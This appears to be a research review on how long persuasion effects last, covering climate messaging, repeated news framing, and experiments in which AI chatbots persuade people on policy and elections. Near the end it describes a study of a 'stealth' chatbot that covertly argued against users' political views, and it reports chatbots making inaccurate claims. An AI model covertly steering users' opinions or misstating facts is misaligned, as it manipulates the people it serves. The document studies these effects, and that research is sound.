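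The opinion pieces changed views on policy, and their effects lasted better than those of the reporting on facts. But support for government action on climate change also faded, so policy views are not always durable. The difference between facts and policy views therefore does not by itself explain the results.

Other climate experiments suggest that factual beliefs and policy views differ more in how far they move initially than in how long the change lasts. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, information about the scientific consensus changed beliefs in the short run but did not increase support for policy action or donations of real money. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either a newspaper article about climate change or a control article. The climate articles raised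 belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. But an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07, so the last three can hardly have moved.

### A warning about AI followed by an opposing view

Suppose someone reads an article warning that AI could cause human extinction, and a week later reads a column that dismisses the danger as science fiction. If the climate result applies here, most of the rise in the reader's risk estimate would fade within weeks even without the column, and the column would remove much of the rest. If the opinion-piece result applies instead, about half of the rise would last a month, provided the reader saw no counterargument. In the AI Impacts polls, more people lowered their estimates than raised them when counterarguments accompanied the argument, which suggests that views on AI risk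 can also be reversed.

The sceptical climate articles attacked the science itself, so their results are a poor guide to how well an argument about racing China would work. Someone making that argument can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and claim that slowing down would only let China build it first. A reader who finds this convincing might keep the higher estimate of extinction risk but stop supporting regulation. A follow-up survey with questions only about risk would then show a lasting effect, even though the campaign's gain in support for regulation had disappeared.

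The loss also depends on how many readers see an opposing message. Suppose a warning raises risk estimates by 6 points, and 3 remain after a month without opposition. If 40% of readers then see a sceptical column that wipes out the effect on them, the average effect falls to 1.8 points. If the column leaves 45% of the effect, as in the experiment on the scientific consensus, the average is 2.3. We can't estimate from the climate study what share of an AI campaign's readers would come across such a column, because the researchers decided who read a sceptical article.

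There is also no consensus on AI extinction risk like the one on climate change. A sceptical column about AI can quote eminent researchers, which might make it more convincing than an attack on climate science. But readers who already know that experts disagree may be less swayed by a sceptic. Political loyalties could also change the result. Sceptical climate articles had more influence on Republicans, whose party has often opposed climate policy, while the parties' positions on AI risk are less settled.

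The follow-up study of extinction estimates proposed earlier could test whether a sceptical column reverses the warning's effect by randomly giving the column to half of each group after the first week. The four resulting groups would see the warning, the column, both or neither. If 2.8 points of the warning's effect remained and the standard deviation were 25 points, researchers would need about 2,500 people per group at the last survey to have an 80% chance of detecting that the column had removed the whole effect. They would need about 10,000 per group to detect that it had removed half.

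## One climate message against three, followed for ten weeks

The effect of a single news article on climate science faded within weeks, but a campaign can send another. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested whether this makes the effect last longer. The researchers gave 2,588 people either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and surveyed them in five waves over as much as ten weeks. The effect of three messages was much more durable in the short term but no larger, and the advantage was gone after eight weeks.

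### Results after one week and eight weeks

A week after treatment, 32% of the initial effect remained for one message and 83% for three. After eight weeks, only 6% to 8% remained in either case. The researchers found no sign of backlash against the messages, and no difference in their effects between supporters of different parties.

These figures are probably all retained shares, because the researchers compare the eight-week figures directly with the one-week ones. But the abstract describes the last figure as the share of "individuals remaining persuaded", which could also mean 6% to 8% of all participants. In that case, if one message had persuaded 20% of participants at first, 32% of that would be 6.4% of all participants, so almost nothing would have faded between the first week and the eighth.

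They also seem to have counted the weeks from the last message. Counting from the first would have favoured the group that received three messages, because its last message would have been more recent at each survey. If the messages were a week apart, a survey ten weeks after the first would come only eight weeks after the third. If they were two days apart, the one-week survey would come only three days after the third.

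The abstract does not give separate results for the two-day and weekly gaps, so a campaign can't use it to decide how far apart to send its messages.

### How the rate of decay changed

If the effect of one message had kept shrinking to 32% of its size every week, the share left after eight weeks would have been

0.32^8 = 0.0001

or about a hundredth of one percent. An effect of 6 points would have fallen below 0.001 points. The 6% to 8% that remained is hundreds of times more, so the decay must have slowed. The effect lost 68% of its size in the first week, but to fall from 32% to 7% over the next seven weeks it had to lose only about 20% a week.

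With three messages, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Keeping 83% each week would leave 23% of the effect after eight weeks, about three times what actually remained. The effect lost 17% in the first week and then about 30% of the remainder each week, so its decay seems to have sped up. Neither a constant rate nor a curve with a floor would produce this pattern, but a modest error in the 83% figure could. If the true figure was 72%, a constant rate would leave 7% after eight weeks.

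The remaining 6% to 8% may not be permanent either. Suppose the immediate effect was 0.3 standard deviations, about as large as that of the MSNBC video on technology companies, and the researchers had split participants evenly between one message, three messages and a control group. Then 7% of the effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, while the standard error would be about 0.05 even if nobody dropped out, so the remaining effect would be indistinguishable from zero.

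The table fills in the weeks between the two surveys by assuming that each effect shrank at a constant rate from the first week to the eighth, ending at 7%.

| Weeks since the last message | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 83% |
| 2 (interpolated) | 26% | 58% |
| 4 (interpolated) | 17% | 29% |
| 8 | 7% | 7% |

By this estimate, three climate messages kept less of their effect after a month than a single newspaper opinion piece, which kept about half. A message's content may therefore matter more than how often people receive it. Like the news reports on climate science, these messages may have worked largely as reminders, so repeating a warning about AI that contains new information could give different results.

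### What the extra messages add

The second and third messages must have made the effect fade more slowly, as well as restoring its strength. A week after the third message, 83% of the effect remained, compared with 32% a week after a single message. If each message had only restored the effect to its peak, and it had then faded as before, 32% would have remained in both cases.

Showing people several messages could help a campaign keep opinion changed until a decision. Suppose a video raises support for an AI bill by 6 points. Based on the percentages in the table, support two weeks later would still be 1.5 points higher among people who saw it once and 3.5 points higher among people who saw three such videos. If the vote came after eight weeks, support would be only about 0.4 points higher in both groups, so the extra videos would not have helped unless the campaign sent more of them nearer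 the date.

If the campaign knows the date of the vote in advance, it could instead show one video just before it. That should work about as well as a series, since three messages had no larger peak effect than one.

A campaign with a fixed budget also has to choose between repeating a message and reaching more people. After a week, three messages to the same person had 2.6 times the effect of one. If a campaign can pay for 300,000 viewings, showing the video once to 300,000 people would leave them 1.9 points more supportive after a week, while showing it three times to 100,000 people would leave them 5 points more supportive. The total change is about 16% larger with the single viewing, assuming the additional people are as easy to reach and persuade as the first 100,000. Repetition makes more sense when the audience is limited, such as the voters in one legislator's district.

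The climate results are no reason to expect a campaign's effect to grow with each message. If the first video adds 6 points, a second and third may well add nothing to the peak. The researchers could have missed a small increase, since measuring whether effects add up can take thousands of people per group, but a doubled or tripled peak would have been much easier to detect.

### Repeated news articles

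An earlier experiment on news coverage also found that repetition did little to increase the peak effect. *What a difference a day makes?* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2011) tested how 1,324 people responded to articles about Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union. One version described economic opportunities for the EU market and the other described risks. Some participants read a second article with the same slant after 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks, and then gave their opinions again.

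The difference between people who had read two favourable articles and people who had read two unfavourable ones can be calculated from the published averages, on a seven-point scale:

| Gap between the articles | After the first article | After the second article |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 day | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 1 week | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| 2 weeks | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The second article seems to have added most when people read it a day after the first, but each of these groups had only 21 to 46 people, and none of the changes within a group was statistically significant. Lecheler and de Vreese conclude that repetition did not systematically strengthen the effect. They measured opinions right after the second article, so their results do not show whether reading two articles made the effect last longer.

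*The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time* (Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, 2015) measured how much news articles changed opinions and how long the change lasted. The researchers randomly assigned 296 Dutch adults to read articles for or against spending more on care for the elderly. Some read one article, and others read four different articles with the same slant, the first at the start and the rest after a day, a week and two weeks. Both groups gave their opinions the same number of times, so those who read four articles did not have extra practice at answering.

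The next table shows how much more readers of favourable articles supported the spending than readers of unfavourable ones did, again on a seven-point scale.

| Time since the first article | One article | Four articles |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| Six weeks | -0.05 | 0.48 |

Unlike in the climate experiment, the peak effect more than doubled. The repeated-exposure group had just read its fourth article when it answered at two weeks, so comparing the two columns in the two-week row exaggerates how much longer its effect lasted. The effect of four articles kept 43% of its size four weeks after the last one, while the effect of a single article kept 29% after two weeks. The 43% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 77%, and the 29% is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or 100%.

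The increase in the peak came mostly from the unfavourable articles. Average support among their readers fell from 4.33 after the first article to 3.92 after the fourth. Four weeks later it was 4.37, about the same as after the first article. The extra effect of repetition therefore disappeared here too, although the difference between the two sides remained.

Repeating a warning about AI might raise the peak in the same way, because the warning is also bad news. But Lecheler and de Vreese did not find that articles about risks gained more from repetition, and in Margalit and Raviv's experiment unfavourable comments about AI had a weaker effect than favourable ones. The variety of arguments in the four articles the Dutch participants read may also matter, because someone who sees the same AI video four times learns much less from the last viewing.

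At six weeks, the estimated effect of four articles was similar for people with low (0.45), moderate (0.47) and high (0.48) political knowledge. Only the estimate for moderate knowledge was statistically significant, because it was the most precise. *Watching the News Over … and Over Again* (Communication Currents, 2015), a summary by the same researchers, reports that repetition affected people with moderate knowledge most strongly, but these estimates give a campaign no reason to aim its repeated messages at that group.

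Lecheler and colleagues suggest that repetition could make an effect last by making an argument come to mind more easily or by giving people more chances to learn it. The climate results fit the first explanation better, because if people had learned more from three messages than from one, they should still have had some advantage after eight weeks.

### Repeated partisan editorials

Levendusky's experiments with partisan media suggest that repeating a message increases its peak effect, but only to a limited extent. In the experiment cited by Baum and colleagues, people read either editorials that matched their political views or articles unrelated to politics. A second exposure to the editorials polarised readers further, but by less than the first. *Why Do Partisan Media Polarize Viewers?* (Levendusky, 2013) reports that the effects of partisan programmes were still detectable several days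 later.

Polarising people is different from persuading them on a single issue, because an editorial that matches someone's views pushes them further in a direction they already favour, while many people who see a warning about AI have no firm view to strengthen. A campaign that mostly reaches people who are already worried would be closer to Levendusky's case.

### Three messages and months of advertising

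The television campaign in Texas shows that frequent exposure alone does not make effects last as those of the three climate messages did. If 83% of the effect of Rick Perry's ten advertisements a week had remained in the week after they stopped, his support would have been about 3.9 points higher. The estimated effect for that week was close to zero and, although imprecise, makes a 3.9-point effect very unlikely. One reason may be that viewers at home ignored many of the advertisements.

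Sustained exposure can also involve far more than three messages. In September 2020, researchers paid 304 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. They watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. That is about 25 hours over a month, compared with 15 minutes for three five-minute videos. An experiment with three videos can't show the effect of such a large change in the news someone watches.

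Some evidence suggests that longer advertising campaigns can have lasting effects. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* compares people targeted by climate advertisements on social media with a control group, 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after the advertisements launched. Two of the three sets of advertisements had significant effects over the whole period. One raised the odds that people held an accurate belief about the speed of climate change to about 2.25 times the control group's. If half of the control group held that belief, 69% of the treated group would. The third set had no significant effect, probably because the survey question was badly worded.

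That looks much more durable than the 6% to 8% left after eight weeks in the climate panel. But the surveys were timed from the launch, so any advertisements still running could have sustained the effect. These were also quasi-experiments, which lack the full protection of random assignment, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

A long campaign may also tire its audience. Lecheler and colleagues note that people in some persuasion research began to resist a message after as few as three repetitions, although their own study found no such reversal with four news articles. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research in which repeated climate messages became more exhausting to read for people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority, and made them less likely to support climate action. People with a favourable view found the messages easier to read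 each time and became more supportive. The climate panel found no differences between parties, but party is only a rough guide to trust in scientists.

In *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, participants read threatening news about climate change on three consecutive days in one experiment and seven in another, and their fear did not fade. An AI campaign could therefore probably repeat a warning for a week without the audience's fear fading, but each repetition might make people who distrust AI researchers less willing to support regulation.

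## Conversations with AI chatbots, remeasured after one to ten months

Unlike a few short messages, a conversation with a chatbot can include dozens of claims and answers to a person's objections. Researchers have tracked the effects of such conversations on political opinions for up to ten months. In one study, roughly two fifths of the effect remained after one month, and in another, about a seventh remained after five to ten months.

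### One month after talking to GPT-4o

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The control group talked to a model about everyday subjects, such as cats or mobile phones. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee.

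In the first of three experiments, the researchers surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. By then, 36% of the immediate effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another. When the researchers compared models, the same version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points. If its immediate effect in the first experiment was similar, 3.1 to 3.6 points remained after a month.

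The first set of conversations covered ten positions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, and the second drew on nearly 700. Even if regulating AI was one of those 700, it can't have affected the result much, because there were fewer than 40 persuasive conversations per position on average. The retained shares are similar in the two sets, which suggests that they don't depend on a few unusual topics.

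In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) also found an effect after a month, and took more care to avoid demand effects. 811 Americans talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. The chatbot argued to the treated group that support should stay at its current level, the middle of a seven-point scale, and discussed the same subject with the control group without trying to persuade them. The persuasive conversations moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle. About 29 days later, 70% of participants answered a survey that looked unrelated, with a different design and a different researcher's name, and the effect was still statistically significant.

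### Ten months after talking to an AI or an expert

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. In three experiments, 4,055 people had text conversations about ten UK policies with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political subject. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the policies, and paid them to prepare.

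The AI was more persuasive than every group. Immediately after the conversation, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12.

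In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 (69%) rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). The table shows the effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Conversation partner | Immediate effect | Effect after 5 to 10 months | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
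| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (-1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's effect had shrunk a lot by the follow-up but was still detectable, while the humans' effect was not. This is only weak evidence that the AI's effect faded more slowly. If the humans had also kept 14% of their effect, 1 point would have been left, which is well inside the confidence interval. The AI's lead would then have been 0.8 points, which also fits the data. Even if the AI's immediate effect were known exactly, the share it kept could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

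The follow-up gives no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had a reason to expect that it would. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections.

The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to be a demand effect. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the 11 points that disappeared.

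Dropout does not seem to explain the AI's lead over humans at follow-up. People who had talked to humans were as likely to return as those who had talked to the AI, and the lead remained when the researchers adjusted for dropout in several ways. However, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. Participants had about four conversations each, sometimes in more than one experiment, so some may have discussed the same policy with different partners, which would make the effects of AI and human partners harder to separate.

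Combined with the GPT-4o result, these figures suggest that the decay slows down. If an effect of 12.9 points fell to 40% of its size every month, the amount left after ten months would be

12.9 × 0.4^10 = 0.001 points

The estimate of 1.9 points is far higher. Suppose instead that 40% of the effect, or 5.2 points, was left after the first month, and that it then shrank by a constant percentage each month to 1.9 points by the tenth. Its half-life over those nine months would be about six months. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models and participants, and it doesn't show whether the last 1.9 points would eventually disappear.

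### Donations four and a half months later

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate to Save the Children. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a non-political conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

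About 4.5 months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (confidence interval -2.2 to 5.0).

This does not show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on opinions. If 14% of the AI's effect on donations had lasted, as 14% of its effect on policy opinions did, the remaining effect would have been 3 pence. An effect that small would usually have gone undetected, because with only 341 people in the control group, the standard error of the AI's effect was 2.4 pence even before anyone dropped out.

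The charity still kept what people gave on the first day. For the same reason, a campaign may do better to ask people at the end of a conversation to sign a petition or write to a politician than to hope they will do so months later.

### Candidates in the 2024 US election

Choosing between well-known candidates is a harder test of persuasion, because most voters already have a firm preference. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The published results imply that the two groups' preferences then differed by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. More than a month later, 84% of participants answered again.

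Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. They estimated this by looking at whether the people who had changed most during the conversation were still furthest from their original answers at the follow-up, not by comparing the two groups. On average, 0.34 points remained for each point that a person had moved at first. This falls to 0.25 if everyone who failed to return is assumed to have gone back to their original opinion. In a direct comparison of the two groups, 26% of the effect remained, but the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

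The first method is more precise, but it measures how long any change in a person's answer lasts, whatever caused it. Someone might change their answer because explaining their views made them reconsider, rather than because of anything the AI wrote. If such changes last, they raise the figure even if the AI's own effect has disappeared. Careless answers just after the conversation would lower it. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the AI caused every change during the conversation, so the simulations could not reveal either problem.

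Comparing the groups directly also has a weakness, because the results are erratic when effects are this small. Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. At the follow-up the difference was 3.0 points, a retained share of 97%. The pro-Trump AI had raised intended votes for Trump by 2.2 points, but only 0.04 points, or 2%, remained. This contrast is more plausibly due to chance than to a real difference between the two candidates. Adding the two effects together gives a retained share of 57%.

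Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The AI raised intended votes for the candidate it supported by 6 to 10 points, compared with an AI that supported the rival. With effects this large, a follow-up would have measured more precisely how much of the change lasted, but the researchers describe a follow-up only for the United States.

### Eighteen weeks after discussing kidney markets or free trade

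*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, measured participants' attitudes immediately after they talked with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later. The conversations were about two controversial policies, free trade and legal markets for kidneys. The chatbot argued from consequences, argued from moral duties, appealed to emotions or told stories. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later.

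After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect. But after eighteen weeks, all the approaches combined still had a detectable effect. Both findings are consistent with several approaches having small lasting effects that the researchers could detect only by pooling the data. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other approaches.

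People who vividly remembered talking to the chatbot had changed their attitudes more, but remembering its argument accurately made no difference. This fits the idea that people can keep a judgement after forgetting the arguments behind it. However, people who found the chatbot convincing may have had more reason to remember the conversation.

### Moral judgements that seemed to keep changing

One small experiment appears to contradict the pattern of decay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that a chatbot's influence grew over two weeks. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change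 their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question.

The researchers calculated how far each rating moved in the chatbot's direction, as a proportion of the original rating. The average rose from 0.087 just after the conversations to 0.158 at the follow-up, which 47 people completed. The average for the neutral conversations also rose, from -0.020 to 0.030, so the treatment effect grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

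That increase is about a third of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The later estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could have almost vanished or more than doubled. Teng and colleagues also compared the ratings themselves and found no significant change between the end of the conversations and the follow-up.

The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift the same way when people repeat a questionnaire. The neutral scenarios were a poor check for this drift because they mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, the experiment is too small to be a good reason to expect chatbots' effects to grow, especially since the chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared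 after two weeks.

### Whether conversation slows decay

A conversation could have a larger effect than a text after several months because its effect fades more slowly, or because its effect starts larger and fades at the same rate. The table compares the chatbot results with those for newspaper opinion pieces. The opinion pieces' effects are converted to points using an assumed standard deviation of 25 points for answers on a 100-point scale.

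| Message or conversation | Time since | Immediate effect (points) | Effect left (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | 13 | 6.5 | About 50% |
| GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | About 8.6 | 3.1 to 3.6 | 36% to 42% |
| AI for Harris or Trump | Over a month | 2 to 3 | Under 1 | 26% to 34% |
| AI on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

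After a month, the share of the original effect that remained was no larger for the chatbots than for the opinion pieces. The remaining effect of the opinion pieces was also larger in points, but this comparison is rough because the pieces were about different topics and the researchers wrote questions to match each one. The AI study with the longest follow-up had the smallest remaining share of the three, as one would expect if the effects fade over time.

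Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversing with a model immediately moved opinions more than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. If the conversation and the message both kept 40% of their effects after a month, GPT-4o's 2.9-point advantage would shrink to 1.2 points.

Much of this advantage may come from the amount of information. At 294 words per reply, an AI would write nearly 1,800 words in a typical six-exchange conversation, about nine times the length of the short message. In a second experiment, Walter had some participants chat with GPT-4o, which was given a list of arguments about immigration, while others read the same list as plain text. Both formats moved people towards the middle of the scale, with no significant difference between them. A campaign that can get people to read a long article may therefore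 gain little from a chatbot, though people may be more willing to spend ten minutes chatting than reading.

Conversations also differ in what they ask people to do. The doorstep conversations in Miami, which still had an effect after three months, asked voters to reflect on their own experiences. In the UK experiments, most of the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. Their conversations were no more persuasive than fact-based ones at first, and the overall effect of the human persuaders was undetectable at the follow-up. But the UK conversations were typed exchanges with strangers about ten different policies, so they don't closely test the Miami method.

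If conversation mainly produces a larger initial effect, a campaign that uses it can expect more support at any given date, but not necessarily support that fades more slowly than it would after an article. For example, if 40% of each effect remained after a month, a conversation that raised support for an AI bill by 12 points would leave a gain of 4.8, while a video that raised it by 6 would leave 2.4. The gap between the two would shrink at the same rate, from 6 points to 2.4.

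### A chatbot that argues AI is dangerous

The UK results are most relevant to a chatbot that argues for regulating AI, because they also concern support for government policies. Changes in estimates of extinction risk may fade at a different rate. None of these experiments was designed to test warnings about AI, so it is a guess that such warnings would retain the same share of their initial effect.

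The AI's advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the policy (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Many people know little about AI risk, so a chatbot might have a large immediate effect on them. But ten months of news would give the comparison group plenty of time to catch up.

The chatbot would also need enough facts to cite. In the UK experiments, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. An argument for regulation could draw on real incidents, surveys of experts and existing laws. The case for extinction risk depends more on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet, so a chatbot making it may have fewer facts to cite and lose some of its usual advantage.

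Chatbots that make more claims can also make more false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under most instructions, but only 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information. Participants in the study with expert persuaders were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Over several months, though, people might hear a correction from a friend or a journalist. If a campaign's chatbot had exaggerated, its effect on attitudes could then fade more than usual.

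People would probably also know that the warning came from an AI, whereas the UK participants did not know whether they were talking to one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But a chatbot that warns about AI is an example of what it warns about. Some people might trust it more because it seems to argue against its makers' interests, while others might find the warning absurd or wonder who told the chatbot to give it.

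The follow-up study of extinction estimates proposed earlier could include a chatbot. One group would discuss AI risk with it, another would read the same claims in an article, and a control group would talk to a chatbot about something else. If the conversation and the article had similar effects at first but different effects later, the format would have changed how quickly the effects faded.

A long follow-up would need many more people than a short one. If the chatbot's immediate effect is 12.9 points, answers have a standard deviation of 25, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, researchers would need about 370 people per group at that survey for an 80% chance of detecting what remains. To detect an effect of 1.9 points after ten months, they would need about 2,700 per group, or about 1,400 with the adjustment for original answers described earlier. Testing whether the conversation's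 effect fades more slowly than the article's would take even more people, because the difference between two small remaining effects is usually smaller than either effect.

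## Eight weeks of chatbot persuasion in ordinary use

In the chatbot experiments described so far, researchers recruited people to discuss a subject chosen for them. At home, people rarely use a chatbot to hear arguments against their own opinions. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when its subject came up. Over eight weeks, it changed attitudes about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

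The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The relative gap looks wider there, but the stealth effect is so small that a one-point change in it would either halve the ratio or reduce the effect to zero.

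If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, each effect has a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect would run from about -0.05 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero or as much as a third of the open conversation's effect. "Tenfold" is therefore a rough figure, although chance can't explain the whole gap. Adjusting for people's original attitudes would narrow the interval somewhat. A real shift of 1 point across an electorate could decide a close referendum, but this experiment is too small to show whether there was one.

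### Low exposure and decay

A message can fail to change average opinion because few people take it in, or because those who do later return to their old views. Suppose a video raises concern about AI by 6 points among people who watch it, and a campaign sends it to 1,000 people. If only 100 watch, average concern among the 1,000 rises by 0.6 points. If all 1,000 watch but nine tenths of the effect fades within a month, the increase after that month is also 0.6 points.

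A single survey at the end of the month could not distinguish these cases, which call for different remedies. A campaign with low exposure needs to reach more people or hold their attention longer, while one whose effects decay needs to repeat its message or send it closer to the vote. Many campaigns will have both problems, and the losses compound. If 100 people watch and 40% of the effect on them lasts, the average rises by only 0.24 points.

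Most survey experiments make people take in the message (forced exposure), so their follow-up waves measure only decay. In Kalla's stealth group, persuasion could be lost either because people didn't take in the message or because its effect decayed. Dividing 0.034 by 0.36 gives 9%, but this is therefore not the share of the effect that was retained.

Low exposure is the most likely main cause of the gap. People mostly use chatbots to get things done, so a single economic policy will seldom come up. Of the 625 active ChatGPT users studied in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 84.4% said that productivity was their most frequent use. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for about 77% of use. Some questions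 about politics would count as seeking information, but these figures don't show how many.

Suppose someone starts three conversations a day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of touching on the policy. Over eight weeks, they would have 168 conversations, and only about 29% of such users would encounter the chatbot's argument at least once. The true share could be lower, because people interested in economics would raise the policy repeatedly and others never would. Participants may also have kept using another chatbot for some questions.

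Kalla similarly concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from AI persuasion, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. But the abstract does not report how often the policy came up or how much persuasive text people saw. The role of low exposure is therefore an inference, and other explanations need to be tested against the size of the gap.

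### How much decay could explain

An argument that someone encountered in the second week would have lost some of its effect by the end of the eight weeks. To see how much this could matter, suppose that everyone in the stealth group encountered exactly one argument, on a random day, and that it was initially as persuasive as the open conversation. How much of the effect remained at the end would then depend on how fast it faded.

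The evidence suggests that chatbots' persuasive effects fade fairly slowly over this period. In the UK experiment, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 participants, in which a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% remained. The effects of single climate messages and television advertisements faded faster.

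The table applies each of these rates. The last column shows what share of the stealth group would have had to encounter one full-strength argument to produce the effect Kalla measured.

| Source of the decay rate | Average share left at the end | Expected effect if everyone met one argument (SD) | Share of people needed for 0.034 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on immigration | 66% | 0.24 | 14% |
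| GPT-4o on UK policies | 48% | 0.17 | 20% |
| One climate message | 22% | 0.08 | 43% |
| Presidential television advertisements | 13% | 0.05 | 73% |

If only decay had reduced the effect, at the rates measured for chatbots, the remaining effect would be five to seven times as large as the one Kalla found, and well above the top of its likely confidence interval. Decay could explain nearly all of the gap only if the effects of the chatbot's arguments faded as fast as those of television advertisements. This is possible, because people may give a remark in the middle of an answer about mortgages no more thought than they give an advertisement. Even then, nearly three quarters of participants would need to have seen an argument as strong as a whole conversation, which seems unlikely for a single policy.

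The researchers may also have measured the open conversation's effect soon after it took place, before it had time to fade. The abstract does not give the timing or report a later survey. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, as with GPT-4o, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the stealth effect at the end of the eight weeks. Measuring the two effects after different delays could make the gap look larger than it is, but a month of fading at that rate would not remove it.

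### Weaker arguments

The stealth chatbot may also have argued less well. It had to fit its case into an answer to another question, and it could not be too forceful without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A chatbot in an open conversation can ask for someone's reasons and reply to each.

Shorter arguments are somewhat less persuasive, but earlier experiments suggest that length alone would not produce a tenfold gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 200-word messages had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. In the later UK comparison, the AI still matched elite debaters when it made only a third as many checkable claims.

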